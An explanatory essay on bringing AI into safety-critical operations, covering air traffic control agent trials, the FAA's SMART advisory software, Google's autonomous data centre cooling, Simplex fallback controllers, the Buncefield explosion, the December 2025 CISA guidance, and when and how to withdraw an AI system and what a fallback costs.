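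Examining the agents in real time revealed another problem, which a test with no time limit would have missed. Richard Cannon of NATS says in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that one agent could keep up with the exam only after its developers limited how far ahead it planned, and that it then struggled with long-term planning. He attributes this to a lack of processing power and considers the design sound.

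The latest results come from *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), in which professional controllers watched both agents handle simulated traffic, with a display of the aircraft that had influenced each decision. The display helped the controllers understand the agents, but they often judged the agents' work to be below the standard of good controlling. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as a risk because it was catching up with another at only 12 knots. At that speed, a gap of 10 nautical miles takes 25 minutes to shrink to 5. Falcon displayed complete plans, which the controllers found useful but harder to interpret. These findings are preliminary, but together with the exam results they suggest that Hawk can be too cautious about a minor conflict and still fail to protect against a serious one.

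The project's next step is shadow mode. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for what it calls the world's first live shadow trial of a sector of airspace, and Aerospace America reports that the project planned it for 2026. Keane and colleagues also list the evidence needed to show that the project's simulator is accurate enough, but don't yet claim to have it all. In one check, the simulator kept at least 92% of aircraft within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of their paths in the training college's own simulator. This shows that one simulator reproduces another, which is enough for the exam but not for real traffic. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the agents as close to human proficiency in routine scenarios, but calls their certified use a significant long-term challenge.

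### Starting with advice

The US Federal Aviation Administration is moving faster with a system that has less authority. Its $875 million SMART software recommends flight routes and schedules to the managers who plan traffic across the whole airspace, while controllers still keep aircraft apart. According to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the rollout will begin at three major airports around Washington. Don Beyer, who represents part of the area in Congress, objects that his constituents will be guinea pigs. Starting at three airports limits how far a mistake can spread. Starting at quieter airports would limit the harm further but reveal less about how the software handles congestion.

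The head of the company that builds SMART says the machine never makes a decision. The pilot can test that claim by recording how often managers reject the software's advice, especially when they are busy. If they almost never reject it, the software has more authority than its advisory role suggests.

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Google took about two years to move AI in its data centres from giving advice to acting within limits. In 2016, Evans and Gao of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that neural networks trained on past sensor readings had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so the system could avoid recommendations that would break operating limits.

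The 40% figure covers only cooling. The total overhead, which also includes electrical losses, fell by 15%. Google's data centres then used about 12% more electricity than the computers inside them, so a 15% cut in that overhead would save less than 2% of the total. That is still a lot of electricity for a company of Google's size, but an executive who heard only "40%" might expect far more.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next step. Operators had found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, much as Swissgrid's staff did with the Optimizer, so Google let the system act directly. Every five minutes, it predicted how different actions would affect energy use and discarded any in which it had low confidence. It then checked the best action against limits set by the operators. The data centre's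 local control system checked the instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional automation at any time.

Savings rose from about 12% at launch to about 30% within months, even though Google deliberately kept the system within a narrower range than it could have used. These are Google's own figures, and they don't show how often the local controls rejected an instruction. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% in later trials at two commercial sites outside Google. Those sites and their existing controls differed from Google's, so the smaller savings don't contradict the earlier figures, but they are probably a better guide for other building owners.

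Cooling is a relatively forgiving place to start because temperatures usually take minutes to become dangerous, which gives the conventional controls time to recover. A grid operator can't assume it will have that much time.

### Limits, checkers and a simpler controller

A system that acts alone needs an operating envelope, the stated conditions under which it may act. Railway engineers call this the operational design domain. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the example of software that inspects photographs of welds. Its envelope specifies image brightness and allows the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 5 millimetres.

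The envelope might allow the grid planner to change any one power plant's output by up to 5 megawatts at a time and 20 megawatts an hour, as long as no more than one line is out of service. Without the hourly limit, twelve 5-megawatt changes could add up to 60 megawatts.

An independent checker can reject an action that the envelope would allow. For the planner, the checker is the separate calculation that tests every proposal for limit violations. But blocking an action isn't always enough, because doing nothing can also be dangerous, and in those cases something else has to take control.

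The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha explained in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), keeps a simple controller ready to take over from a complex one. The complex controller runs the equipment most of the time. The simple one performs less well, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. A decision module monitors the equipment and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the equipment safe. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

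The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the simple controller. Suppose an AI system fills a water tank that overflows at 5 metres. The simple controller only closes the inlet valve, which takes two minutes. The water can rise 10 centimetres a minute, so it may rise another 20 centimetres after the switch. The decision module checks the level once a minute, so the water could already be 10 centimetres above the last reading, and the sensor may read 5 centimetres too low.

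switching level = 5.00 − 0.20 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 4.65 metres

If the module waited until 4.90 metres to switch, the tank could overflow even if the simple controller worked perfectly. Switching at 4.65 metres protects the tank whatever the AI system does, and engineers can show this without understanding the AI system. In return, the plant gives up the top 7% of the tank.

The calculation still assumes that the valve closes and that the sensor is accurate to within 5 centimetres. If the sensor sticks at 4 metres, the AI system keeps filling the tank and the decision module does not intervene, because the two controllers, though otherwise independent, use the same reading.

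A backup sensor helps only if it works. On 11 December 2005, a gauge at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the tank was full, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The official report, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), found that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August.

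Someone therefore has to test the checker, and it shouldn't be the team that built the AI system. That person can feed it bad proposals and false readings on a schedule and confirm that it rejects them. At the water plant, the checker could also compare the tank's level reading with the flow meters. If the meters show that 50 cubic metres have entered the tank and none have left, but the level reading hasn't changed, one of the instruments is wrong. The simple controller should then close the valve without waiting to find out which.

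### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate published their guidance on 3 December 2025, together with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from five other countries. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology. The agencies advise operators to first consider whether an established technology would meet their needs.

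CISA and its partners give their firmest warning about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that a model can produce a plausible but false answer. Under this advice, a language model could still draft a maintenance report, but a dispatcher who relied on one to tell whether a line was safe to touch would be letting it make a safety decision.

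For other AI, they recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop, citing safety concerns and the possibility that AI may be too slow for some equipment. Problems can also escalate before operators notice them. The advice doesn't prohibit such control, so it leaves room for bounded action like Google's. Where AI changes control logic directly, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring a person in.

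The agencies also recommend testing in stages. Operators should begin on equipment built for testing, where simple tests allow quick revisions. They should then test on more realistic systems with real hardware, and move on to testing in live operation only after sufficient testing there.

Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a minimum level of performance or safety. Their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI, and contracts with vendors should specify when operators can switch off AI features. The agencies don't say what the thresholds should be, which is reasonable in guidance for every sector but leaves the hardest decision to the operator.

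An example in the guidance shows how easily an operator could get that decision wrong. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. Its success measures are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, which leaves out the risk that the AI misses a failure and staff skip an inspection because they expect a warning.

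The guidance is voluntary, so an operator can ignore all of it without breaking a rule, unless a regulator or a contract imposes the same duties.

### When to withdraw the system, and who decides

Some triggers for withdrawal can be automatic, such as missing readings or conditions outside the operating envelope. A gradual decline is harder to detect. Suppose the grid company's checker normally rejects one proposal in 1,000, and the planner makes 288 a day. If a single rejection triggered withdrawal, the company would withdraw a healthy planner about every four days. If it took three rejections in a day, the company would do so only about once a year. If the planner got worse and the checker rejected one proposal in 100, the three-rejection rule would have about a 55% chance of triggering withdrawal each day, so it would usually do so within two days.

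The company can withdraw the planner partway, from action to advice or from advice to shadow mode, while engineers investigate. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that detecting a change in the data is feasible, but deciding what to do next is harder. Retraining a model can mean redefining its operating envelope as well, which is slow and expensive.

The dispatcher on shift should be able to withdraw the planner at once, without asking permission. Only someone else should be able to restore it, preferably the person the company has named to answer for its failures, because the shift that has just lost the planner is under the most pressure to get it back. Waiting for senior approval to withdraw a system can be harmful. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after requests to its remote staff had surged.

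Withdrawing the planner has its own dangers. A storm that pushes it outside its operating limits also gives the dispatchers more to do, so they get its work back when they are already busier than usual. A company that staffs for ordinary days with the planner running will have too few people when it needs the fallback.

The drills Bainbridge recommended to maintain operators' skills also test whether the fallback works. The company might switch the planner off for one announced shift a month and have operators practise handling storms on a simulator. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other instruments and their own senses. For example, an operator might notice that a pump sounds wrong while the screen shows normal operation.

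### Whether the savings survive the fallback

Critics can object that keeping a fallback cancels the savings that justified automation. A company that buys an AI planner to employ fewer dispatchers loses those savings if it keeps the dispatchers as a fallback.

Suppose the planner saves €3 million a year. Keeping one extra dispatcher on duty around the clock takes about five and a half full-time staff and costs €550,000 a year. Simulator training and maintenance of the old control software cost another €450,000. The fallback then costs €1 million a year, a third of the savings. If losing the planner in a storm with no fallback would cost €20 million, dropping the fallback saves money only if this happens less than once in 20 years on average. The company couldn't learn that from experience any time soon. After five years without such an event, the rate could still be as high as one every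 20 months, by the rule of three.

The objection is weaker where the savings come from better decisions. Swissgrid attributes its savings to buying control energy more cheaply, and Google's came from using less electricity, so both can keep people and conventional controls available and still save money. The objection is much stronger for robotaxis, because a company that kept a driver in every car would save nothing on drivers. As a fallback, Waymo's cars stop and request help. This costs little on an ordinary day, but it failed when hundreds of cars needed help at once.

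The objection is strongest where automation lets a system carry more than people could manage alone. In simulations at the German Aerospace Center, human controllers working with a digital controller handled up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*. If a sector's limit rose from 40 aircraft to 50 because of such a result, a failure of the digital controller would leave the human with ten aircraft too many, and aircraft can't stop and wait. Neighbouring sectors would need room for the extra traffic, and keeping that room free would use up some of the capacity gained.

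A fallback can perform worse than the normal service. Without the planner, dispatchers could run the grid with larger reserves and fewer switching operations, which would cost more per hour but be simpler to manage. The company could then plan for a few expensive days a year instead of a full second control room. It should include those days, the drills and the extra staff in the business case before it buys the planner. If the planner is profitable only when these costs are left out, the company is counting the removal of a safeguard as a saving.
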